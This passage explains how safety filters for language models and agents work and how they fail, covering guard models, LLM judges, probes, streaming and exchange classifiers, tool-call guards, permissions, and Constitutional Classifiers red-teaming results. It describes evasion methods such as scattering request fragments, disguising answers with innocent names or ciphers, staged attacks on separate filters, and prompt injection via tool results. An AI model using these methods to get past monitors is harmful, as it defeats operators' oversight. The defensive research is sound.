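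The security vendor F5 recommends small classifiers where patterns are stable, definitions are narrow and decisions have to be very fast. Stable patterns suit them because a classifier trained on many jailbreaks learns what jailbreaks tend to look like, so it can miss one in a new style or a harmful request that has no disguise. A detector that looks for trickery would find little in the plain claims of permission in Talos's logs.

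### Guard models

A guard model is built from a full language model, so it can interpret text much better than a small classifier can. Its input is usually a fixed template containing the prompt, or the prompt and the answer, along with a list of forbidden categories. It outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with the violated category. This is much quicker than writing an answer because the label is only a few tokens long.

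*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, describes the main detector families. Llama Guard 4, based on Meta's Llama 4, has 12 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, based on Qwen3, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Training sets have grown from about 14,000 examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. Newer models from other companies include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1.

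Results vary a lot between comparisons of these models, but Qwen3Guard tends to do well and Llama Guard tends to do badly on adversarial prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several guard models on 1,445 prompts from 12 categories of attack. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard labelled 85.3% correctly, followed by the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard with 82.8%. The worst model scored 38.0%. The Llama Guard models passed 97–99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones, a weakness that complaints from honest users would not reveal.

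A larger guard model is not reliably better. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* gives a striking case.

In this 2026 benchmark, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 detected 76% of the threats, and the 8-billion-parameter version detected 33%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model with no training as a guard detected 54%. The exact order may not mean much, because the test had only about 100 prompts and a detection rate alone doesn't show how many harmless prompts a detector would block. Both versions of Llama Guard 3 took about 0.17 seconds per prompt despite the difference in size.

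*RealGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing safeguard, also found that larger models scored higher, as expected, but the effect was smaller. The smallest Qwen3Guard trailed the largest by at most 4.2 points on six summary scores. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its predecessor on five of the six, so an operator shouldn't assume that a newer version is better.

Small models may catch attacks but raise more false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a search for a guard that could answer within 100 milliseconds in a commercial service. Some smaller models rejected adversarial requests about as well as larger ones but blocked far more legitimate traffic, so the paper describes them as unsuitable. It reports a much better compromise with a Qwen3 model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

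Tests disagree partly because they follow different policies. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and *RealGuard* reports scores for a strict mode, which counts this label as unsafe, and a loose mode, which doesn't. Switching the largest model from loose to strict lowered its score on one test set by 7 points and raised it on another by 17. The test sets probably define "unsafe" differently, so no single setting can match them all. Similarly, a guard model typically misses content because it was trained on its developer's definition of what is forbidden, which may differ from the operator's.

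Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is one of the broader recent comparisons. It gave each model the same 7,232 prompts and ranked the models by the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe and the recall $R$ is the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags. It found no single best guardrail, since some models catch more and others block less. The firm ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, though it says that it did the analysis independently. It tested only prompts, from three fixed public sets, so the ranking is a reasonable way to make a shortlist but a poor guide to how the models would fare against someone who adapts.

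### LLM judges

An LLM judge can reason step by step about whether the policy in its prompt applies before it gives a verdict. The operator can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model. This is the main appeal for a company whose rules change often or don't match a standard list.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model, because OpenAI fine-tuned it to classify text, but like a judge it reads whatever policy the operator supplies and reasons about it. It comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to *TRACE*, the smaller one can explain its verdicts and accept custom categories, while Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard can do neither. The model has no default policy, so the quality of its verdicts depends on what the operator writes. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its comparison, for example, distinguishes a request for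 help with harm from a "benign mention" in news, fiction or education, and gives examples of each.

Having a judge reason before its verdict seems to help, though not always. In a January 2025 paper, the bank Capital One tested this on four open models, all now old. Detection improved or stayed the same in three of them when the model had to explain first. The judges still performed poorly, especially on jailbreaks that contained no harmful question. Fine-tuning on only 400 good responses, along with some bad ones for contrast, then raised detection by more than 50% and false positives by at most 1.5%. A judge that performs badly at first may therefore need only modest training, which turns it into a guard model.

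How a judge model is used can matter as much as which model it is. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) compared a single reading by GPT-5.2 with a procedure that decodes disguised text, cuts it into overlapping pieces, judges each piece and combines the findings. On jailbreaks in the style of a known automated attack, the single reading caught 59.6% and the procedure caught 98%. Long texts are plausibly harder for a single reading, because a harmful sentence can get lost among harmless ones.

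The size of this gain is uncertain. For the single reading, the paper reports both that every alarm was correct and that 1.67% of harmless prompts set off an alarm, which can't both be true of the same test. The harmless prompts came from a language model and may have been easier to classify than real traffic. Shavit acknowledges that nobody optimised an attack against the procedure.

LLM judges also take a lot of time and compute. Shavit's procedure took up to three times as long as the single reading, which was already slow compared with a small classifier. The NSFOCUS specialist considers a large model excessive for routine network traffic, and his company uses a cascade that starts with small models.

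The attacks that a judge misses are typically texts that argue for a favorable verdict. A judge can interpret claims, excuses and instructions, so an attacker can use them to influence its decision.

Operators can also use LLM judges to check their other detectors. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for running detectors around a chatbot, includes an evaluation tool that uses an LLM judge to decide whether the system followed its policy, and also records delays and model calls. Using a judge saves a lot of labelling by hand. However, if the same model serves as both guard and evaluator, the evaluation will tend to count the guard's mistakes as correct decisions.

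### Activation probes

An activation probe uses the same kind of formula as a small text classifier, but $h$ holds the protected model's activations. The model already computes these to answer, so the probe adds only a small calculation. The developer trains the probe on activations from labelled examples.

A separate guard model has to process the whole text again. Checking only at the end may be too late, and checking often multiplies the computation. A probe can score an answer while the model writes it. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail that takes its signals from inside the protected model, produces a score every 10 tokens in its classification tests.

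Probes were mostly a research topic until recently because they need access to the software that runs the model. 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Ant has released SingProbe, a free system for 29 open models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. SingProbe scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk that the model is making things up. Ant measured a slowdown of less than 0.5% in text generation on one of its production models. It also says that SingProbe beat some public detectors at judging answers, but outsiders would need to confirm this.

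A related method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that its detector, LADE, classified 96.9% of queries correctly on average, against 94.7% for WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison. On the same graphics card, LADE was about 2.5 times as fast as Llama Guard 4 and 16 times as fast as WildGuard. This suggests that a model's computations contain a good deal of information about whether a query is harmful, and that a detector can extract it with little computation.

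A company that rents a model through someone else's service usually can't see the model's activations, so only the provider can install a probe. A probe may also stop working when the model is updated, because the new version has different activations. Probes typically miss requests whose harm doesn't show up in the activations, such as those disguised well enough to produce activations like those of an innocent conversation.

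### Does a neural detector inherit the model's weakness?

All of these detectors except pattern rules are neural networks or read the internals of one, so an attacker who can fool the model might also be able to fool the detector.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors are good evidence for this worry. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a more specific argument about language models. A standard language model turns instructions and data into the same kind of numbers and processes them together. The paper argues that without some enforced separation, no such model can perfectly resist prompt injection. An LLM judge reads its policy and the suspect text this way, so it may follow instructions in the text. Artificial Analysis tells its judge never to follow instructions inside the message, but the judge processes that rule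 together with the message, so the rule doesn't enforce a separation.

The paper compares this to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers have long exploited this by writing data that the computer then runs as a program. Engineers responded with protections that each blocked some kinds of attack, and a good defence required several of them together. The comparison supports the claim that perfect separation is impossible under the present design, but it also suggests that imperfect protections can be well worth having.

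The model and its detector may also fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about software that one AI writes and another checks. If both learned from the same kind of data, the checker will tend to miss the same flaws as the writer. The concern applies to many guardrails. Llama Guard, for example, is built on Llama, and Qwen3Guard on Qwen.

The paper adds that a checker can be fragile even when its blind spots differ. It cites an experiment in which renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's security verdict in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, but Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* describes similar behaviour in a much newer one, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer model refused to examine some code, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same.

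A little probability helps to show what follows. Let $M$ be the event that an attack gets past the model's own training and $D$ the event that the detector misses it. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(M)\,P(D \mid M).$$

Suppose the model and the detector each fail on 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the detector misses 80% of the attacks that fool the model, 8% get past both, and the detector stops only a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The detector's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so operators also need to know $P(D \mid M)$, the probability that the detector misses an attack given that it fools the model. Testers can estimate this by collecting attacks that succeed against the unguarded model and running the detector on them.

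*ChannelGuard* (2026) put checks around several AI agents and recorded which layer stopped each of 90 attacks. The checks stopped all 90 attacks on a Llama model, but the same model had handled all 90 safely without them. The checks were much more useful against prompt injections, which succeeded in 77% of cases against the unprotected Llama model and 10% against the protected one.

### When a second model helps

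The objection is strongest when a detector is a copy of the model it protects, reads the same text and does a similar job. Changing any of these makes the two less likely to fail together.

The model's job is the easiest thing to change. A chatbot has to be helpful and follow instructions, and jailbreaks exploit this. A detector only has to return a verdict, so an attacker who fools it gets only a wrong label. The attacker still needs a text that gets both a useful answer from the chatbot and a clean label from the detector, which is harder than getting either alone. Cloudflare found that models also do better on narrow questions. When it used AI to search its own software for security holes, it got better results by asking separately whether a flaw exists and whether an attacker could reach it.

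Using models with different training also helps. Cloudflare had a second agent, with a different prompt and underlying model, review the first agent's findings without adding any of its own. The second agent caught many false findings that the first missed when checking its own work. Cloudflare says that deliberately setting two agents to disagree worked better than telling one to be careful. But it gives no figures, and nobody was trying to deceive the second agent, so this only indirectly supports using two models against an attacker.

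Detectors probably complement each other best when they examine different evidence. An output filter that reads only the answer never receives the persuasive story in the prompt, although it loses context that might explain the answer. A probe reads the protected model's activations, which the attacker can influence but can't write directly. A check on the account's history uses information from outside the conversation. An attacker can still defeat a combination of these, but is less likely to do so with a single cleverly worded prompt.

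A weak detector will miss many attacks even if it comes from a different family than the model it protects. An operator who can run only one detector should usually pick the one that does best on attacks that already fool the model, whatever family the detector comes from.

The table gives a starting point for common situations. An operator still has to test any candidate on its own traffic.

| Situation | Detector to try first | What to check |
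|---|---|---|
| Answers might leak card numbers or keys | Pattern rules | The same data in another form |
| Every message needs a check with almost no delay | Small text classifier, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Plain harmful requests and new styles of attack |
| The policy is close to a standard list of harms | Guard model, such as Qwen3Guard | Whether the developer's categories match the operator's |
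| The policy is unusual or changes often | gpt-oss-safeguard or an LLM judge | Ambiguous wording in the policy, and texts that argue with the judge |
| A few long or high-stakes texts need close reading | LLM judge that works through the text in pieces | Delay and cost |
| The operator runs the model itself and streams long answers | Activation probe, such as SingProbe | Performance after each change of model |

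## Placing filters on inputs, outputs and tool use

A detector can only classify the text it receives, so its position limits what it can catch. An operator can check the prompt before the model starts, the answer as the model generates it, or both together. If the model is an agent, the operator can also check what its tools return and which actions it requests.

### Before and after the model

An input filter checks a request before the model answers, so blocking the request prevents a harmful answer and saves the computation needed to generate one. But the filter has to predict what the answer would contain. A question about how pesticides affect the nerves might lead to a textbook paragraph or to something much worse, depending on the model and the rest of the conversation. The attacker also has complete control over the wording of the request.

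An output filter checks only the model's response, so it isn't exposed to the persuasive story in the prompt, but it also lacks the context that might explain the response. For example, "Heat it gently for two hours with the lid off" could come from a jam recipe or from instructions for making a drug.

Sharma and colleagues designed their pair of classifiers with this weakness in mind. They trained the input classifier to block harmful questions and prompts that set up a code or otherwise elicit an answer that nobody could understand without the prompt. The output classifier could then focus on answers that were recognizably harmful on their own.

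They tested the pair on prompts sampled from their own red-teaming programme. With only the model's training as a defence, about 14% of these attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The last reduction shows what the output classifier added to the input classifier, but not what it would have caught alone. The starting rate was low, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

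### Deciding before the answer is complete

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, which is called streaming. An output filter that waits for the complete answer makes the user wait too. If the operator shows the text immediately and withdraws it later, the user may already have copied it. The remaining option is to check the answer as the model writes it, which means the filter has to judge the text before it is complete.

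Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much harder this is by running detectors trained on complete answers on growing fragments. A detector with 1.5 billion parameters wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but about 21% when it read them in fragments. For a detector with 7 billion parameters, the figure rose from about 7% to 37%. Both still caught more than 98% of the harmful answers. False alarms increased because each new word was another opportunity for one.

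Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on answers with a label for each word. At each token $j$, the monitor estimates the probability $c_j$ that the answer is harmful, given the prompt and the text so far. It stops the answer at token $i$ if at least $k$ tokens have exceeded a threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}(c_j \ge \theta) \ge k.$$

With a larger $k$, the monitor waits longer before stopping an answer. As $k$ increased, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers that the monitor stopped fell from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

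The largest version of this monitor caught 97% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones. On average, it needed to read the first 18% of a harmful answer, which is about 70 words of a 400-word answer. Answers in the data averaged close to 400 words.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Nearly half the sentences in the harmful answers were harmful, nobody had tried to disguise them, and the test answers came from the same collection as the training data. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists average F1 scores ranging from 62 to 81 for four guard models that read complete answers from six public test sets. Li and colleagues report about 97 on a slightly different version of the same measure, and the gap suggests that their collection was unusually easy.

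An answer that turns harmful late creates a further problem for training. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If the trainer labels every token with the verdict on the whole answer, the detector learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in their activation probe by weighting its training errors. They average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block, and call the result $\bar z_t$. The error at token $t$ then gets the weight

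$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless get almost no weight, so training doesn't penalise it for passing the shared paragraph. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, which makes sense because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. On a fixed set of past jailbreaks, averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

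*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a guard that checks each sentence of the output while the model writes the next one. A buffer releases only sentences that have passed. According to the paper, guards that run on every token are called too often and give unstable verdicts, because fragments of sentences carry so little meaning. Checking whole sentences gives the guard more context but causes a short delay.

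McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) point out in *STACK* that a streaming filter can release the beginning of a harmful answer before it stops the rest, and that an attacker may accumulate these beginnings over many queries. However, the filter scores harmful text as soon as it appears, so the attacker cannot use later text in the answer to change the verdict.

Finally, the system has to act on the filter's decision. In Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until they found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a bug had let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards. Testers therefore need to attack the complete service, because testing the classifier alone would not reveal a bug like this.

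### Two attacks on separate filters

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two classes of attack. Both work because each of the earlier classifiers received only half of the exchange.

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as a large body of program code, and has the model reassemble them. The input filter has little to flag because each piece is harmless on its own and the full request appears only after the model has assembled it.

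In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions answers that call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and others that replace dangerous concepts with metaphors and riddles. The user knows what the words stand for, but an output filter that never receives the prompt can't determine this. A filter can, however, recognise a standard encoding without the prompt.

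An attacker can split a request into scattered pieces to get past the input filter and also have the answer disguised to get past the output filter. The disguised answers resemble the coded answers in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, which did not cover a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer.

### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter of that kind. Their exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone, as an input filter would. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier judges each small batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. The system stores the classifier's earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

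Classifying the output together with the prompt helps against reconstruction because the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. It also helps against disguised answers because the classifier has the prompt that explains them. For example, "food flavorings" is a harmless phrase in a recipe, but not after a prompt that has defined it as something else.

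For the new classifier, Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, with no special training. It roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities in a comparison where they tuned both systems to the same refusal rate on a public set of chats. The two systems protected different Claude models, which makes the comparison less clean, though Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little.

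The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers because it replaced a small output classifier with a larger model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, that had to read every answer. The company later cut this computation sharply with a cascade that begins with an activation probe. A probe works well as the first stage because the model's activations at any point in the answer depend on everything before it, including the prompt. The probe therefore gets the context of an exchange classifier without having to read the conversation again.

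Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may be true of outsiders who see only replies, but McKenzie and colleagues cite other researchers who circumvented activation monitoring. A probe is probably best treated as another detector with its own weaknesses.

McKenzie and colleagues used an output filter that reads only the answer, because they worried that a prompt that fools the input filter might also fool any later filter that reads it. An exchange classifier is exposed to this risk because it reads the prompt as well as the answer. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that, against disguised attacks, the benefit of seeing the prompt outweighs this risk. An operator with the budget for both could run an exchange classifier and an output-only filter together. Cunningham and colleagues mention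 this option but tested the simpler design.

An exchange classifier needs to receive everything the model receives, including attached files, earlier messages and any stored memory. An attacker's code works only if the model knows it, so something in that material must explain it. If the operator leaves out the memory to save computation, an attacker can put the explanation there. This seems plausible, since Talos found users who had already written false claims of permission into an assistant's memory.

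### What disguise costs the attacker

Two attacks of this kind, described earlier, lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which gives four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the milder attack and about a seventh under the harsher one.

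This loss could matter a lot for a long task. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model in which a dangerous process has a number of independent steps and the attacker needs help with each. As a rough illustration, suppose that the chance of getting each step right equals the score on GPQA Diamond. The chance of getting ten steps right is then

$$0.742^{10} \approx 5\% \qquad \text{without disguise, and} \qquad 0.49^{10} \approx 0.08\%$$

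under the milder attack. A novice would be particularly exposed to these errors, because someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell which steps are wrong.

This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, and an expert can recognise a bad step and ask again. Attackers can also look for a disguise that does less damage than either of these.

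Also, neither of the tested attacks used a disguise that depends on the prompt, such as the innocent names for chemicals. Swapping a few names leaves the rest of the answer in ordinary prose, so it might reduce the model's performance much less than scrambling the text does. The GPQA Diamond scores don't measure the effect of swapping names, and output-only filters are least able to detect this kind of disguise.

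The loss may also shrink as models improve. Operators should worry about how capable a model remains under disguise, rather than what fraction of its ability it loses. A stronger model that loses a third of its score could still be more useful to an attacker than an older model that loses nothing. Operators therefore need to repeat the measurement for each new model.

### What a refusal gives away

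If a refusal reveals which component blocked the request, the attacker can work on defeating that component alone. McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, built an open-source pipeline of input and output filters. It stopped every attack in a fixed test of clearly harmful requests, but failed against a staged attack that defeated its components one at a time.

They recommend making refusals look alike whether a filter or the model itself was responsible, for example by having the model write the refusal in both cases. They also recommend running each request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it, because a quick refusal otherwise suggests that the input filter blocked the request. They report that Claude Opus 4's programming interface disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that outsiders could infer it for GPT-5.

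Their other recommendations address attackers who practise on similar detectors before attacking the operator's system. The operator should not publish its detectors or similar ones, either as open weights or through a separate moderation service. Its detectors should also differ from any model the attacker can obtain. The operator can do this by fine-tuning on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

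These measures have drawbacks. Running every stage uses compute to generate answers that nobody will receive. Uniform refusals leave honest users unsure whether to reword the question or give up. The measures also can't hide the output filter's role when a streamed answer stops halfway. Holding back the first few sentences would help only when the harm appears early.

A different approach is to make each failed attempt less informative. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, do this by randomising the prompt around the untrusted text. Applications often put markers before and after such text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who works out the markers can imitate them. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a new pair of markers for each request from a list of $n$ pairs. If $p$ is the average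 chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess, an attacker who knows the whole list succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,p.$$

With 100 pairs and $p = 5\%$, this is just under 6%. A longer list shrinks the first term but does not change $p$, which depends on how well the model respects the markers.

In tests on four models, between 1.8% and 8.2% of attacks succeeded, and the method added less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. The 1,200 attacks were a static set and the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who studies it and aims at $p$. Still, an operator can add the randomisation to a filter with almost no overhead and no other drawback.

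### Filters on what an agent reads and does

In an agent, filters can also check the tool results it reads, such as web pages, files, emails and the output of other programs, and the tool calls it issues, which are requests to run a command, send a message or change a record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that prompt injection can do more harm once a model has passwords or can act, because hidden instructions can then make it disclose data or change things without authorisation, as well as give bad answers.

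A filter on tool results works like an input filter for text written by third parties. It can remove or flag hidden instructions before the model reads them. But many legitimate documents also contain instructions, such as a software manual with commands to run or an email from a colleague asking for a file. The filter therefore needs the user's request as context, and even then it can only estimate which instructions the model will follow.

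A filter on tool calls has better evidence because it receives the exact details of each action before it happens. If the filter can detect that the action is wrong, it doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model. But a harmful action can look ordinary, like the forwarded invoices in the earlier example, so the filter should also receive the user's request and a record of where details such as the recipient's address came from.

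*AIRGuard* (2026) compared a guard on tool calls with putting the same policy in the model's prompt. Attacks succeeded in 22% of cases without protection, 17% with the policy in the prompt, and 4% with the guard. According to the paper, the guard worked better because it doesn't depend on the model to enforce the policy on itself. But the agent scored lower on the paper's measure of usefulness with the guard (75%) than with the policy in the prompt (86%).

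Whether this is a good trade depends on what the agent can do. Losing 11 points of usefulness seems a lot for an assistant that looks up train times, but rather little for one that can make payments. A result for an agent's guardrail means little without both numbers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a report should state the model version, the agent's permissions and its trusted sources. It also cautions that tests in simulated environments can't reproduce every side effect of a real action.

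### Permissions outside the model

For agents, the access control that Glukhov and colleagues recommend consists of permissions. Ordinary software checks each tool call against rules about what this agent may do for this user. It rejects any call the rules don't allow, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to make it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system of this kind on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes prompt injections. The system's strict mode denies every action that would need approval. In its interactive mode, a simulated person can approve some of these actions, but the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, still lost 8.6 percentage points of usefulness. The loss would probably be larger with real people, who aren't always available and can get tired of being asked. They may also start to approve requests out of habit, which would weaken the protection.

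An advantage of permissions is that testers can check them without a clever attacker. For 609 combinations of task and attack, *Bounded Agents* inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's work after its first legitimate call, as if the attacker had already taken full control of the model. This measures the permissions alone, so the result should still hold when someone finds a better way to fool the model.

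Agents in daily use combine such rules with questions to the user. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that their safety controls range from almost none to several layers. It singles out Claude Code, whose permission system has three layers, including a dialogue that asks the user for approval. A sub-agent working in the background can't ask the user, so the system treats its unanswered requests as refused. This is the safe default, but it will sometimes stop background work for no good reason.

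Permissions can't stop an attack that stays within them. If an assistant may email anyone in the company, an injected instruction can still make it send a confidential file to the wrong colleague. The operator can write narrower rules, but each one takes work and blocks some legitimate tasks. It therefore seems sensible to use permissions to restrict actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and to use a filter on tool calls to check ambiguous cases within those limits.

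## Training a detector from a written policy

A detector learns from labelled examples, but an operator with a new policy usually has very few. Collecting them by hand is slow, and the operator has to start again whenever the policy changes. Sharma and colleagues avoided most of this work by having a language model write the examples from the policy. They call the policy a constitution, hence the name Constitutional Classifiers.

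### From rules to examples

The constitution is two lists of rules in plain English, one for forbidden content and one for allowed content. In the published example, the forbidden list covers ways of acquiring, producing and using chemical weapons. The allowed list is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and harmless requests about other subjects, such as gardening advice. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as requests for help making a fake ID, because this detector is meant to recognise only content about chemical weapons. Other safeguards have to deal with forgery.

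The allowed list helps the detector catch attacks as well as avoid blocking honest users. Adding examples generated from it improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained ordinary harmless text. This is probably because operators set the threshold so that nearly all harmless text passes. If a detector confuses harmless chemistry with weapons, the operator has to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

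A model then writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the forbidden examples. Even this model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so another model filters its output. Without this filter, the training data would contain refusals labelled as harmful answers.

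*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic version of this step. A model splits the constitution into single rules and invents expert and amateur characters who speak in different ways. The researchers then combine every rule with every character and with a persuasive setting, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, the model writes one harmful request and one harmless request on a related topic. With 50 rules, 40 characters and 20 settings, this would give 80,000 requests. The pairing should also make shortcuts harder for the detector to learn, since both requests share a character and a setting, and neither detail shows which request is harmful.

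### One rule, worked through

Suppose a homework service has the rule "Do not write work that a student will hand in as their own." A model might produce these three cases from it:

| Case | Request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | "Write my 800-word essay on *Macbeth*. It's due tomorrow." | Block |
| Allowed | "Why does Macbeth kill Duncan?" | Pass |
| Borderline | "Here's my essay. Rewrite the second paragraph so it sounds better." | Unclear |

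The rule doesn't settle the borderline case, because the student will hand in the new paragraph, but getting help with a draft is a normal part of learning. Somebody has to decide and write the decision into the policy, for example by allowing comments and corrections but forbidding new paragraphs. The request is then clearly forbidden, and "Which sentences in my second paragraph are weak?" becomes a useful example of an allowed one. If nobody decides, the model will probably label similar requests inconsistently, and the detector will learn from contradictory labels.

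Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem. For their prototype, they used AI to write extra attacks, along with harmless requests for comparison. They left this material out of the training data for an improved version because many of the "harmless" requests were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier. Examples near the boundary of a forbidden category seem to help only if it is clear how to label them.

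### Variation, harmless text and training

The next step is to vary the examples without changing their meaning. Sharma and colleagues translated them, paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. The essay request is still forbidden when it is written in Spanish or made by a character in a play. At the same false positive rate, detectors generally caught more attacks if they were larger, or were trained on more data or more kinds of variation.

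They also added a large pool of ordinary harmless text. For privacy or other reasons, they bought it from contractors instead of using customers' conversations.

Both filters worked best when training started from a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as a chatbot. A chatbot has already been trained to treat certain content as harmful, and that training may conflict with the policy. For example, it may classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

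The input filter learns to complete a prompt with a judgment of whether the conversation is harmful. The output filter has an extra layer that gives a score after every token. This design was somewhat less accurate, but it made streaming simpler. Training pushes the score at each token towards the label of the complete answer. The highest score so far in the answer gradually replaces the current token's score during training. This matches how the filter works in practice, where later tokens can't undo a decision to stop an answer.

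Finally, the operator checks which harmless requests the detector blocks, adds their categories to the allowed list, and retrains the detector. Early experiments suggested that this loop reduces false positives. The operator can handle new kinds of misuse the same way, by adding a forbidden category and generating examples for it.

### What the 2025 system achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, they invited 405 people to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

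None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When full detail was required, the best participant had answers to six questions across all their reports. The most successful reports succeeded mostly by exploiting the grading, either with questions reworded until they sounded innocent or with very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms.

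However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for practical use. The result therefore shows only that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers for a while.

The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog to the goal of the test. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The detailed results give him some support, because nine reports contained half-detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions.

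An improved version used the chemical-weapons constitution and smaller detectors based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the detectors and 4.4% succeeded with them. The system needed 23.7% more computation. It also refused about 19 more of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations (0.38%), an increase that was not statistically significant.

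Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output filter stopped answers soon enough. They cut off each blocked answer at the point where the filter would have acted, then used a model to judge whether the part the user would already have seen was harmful. It was in 117 of 10,000 cases.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons, from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of the four, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing harmful words with innocent ones.

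Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, the demonstration shows a limit of the 4.4% figure, which came from a fixed set of attacks. People who could keep trying found a universal jailbreak within a week.

### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

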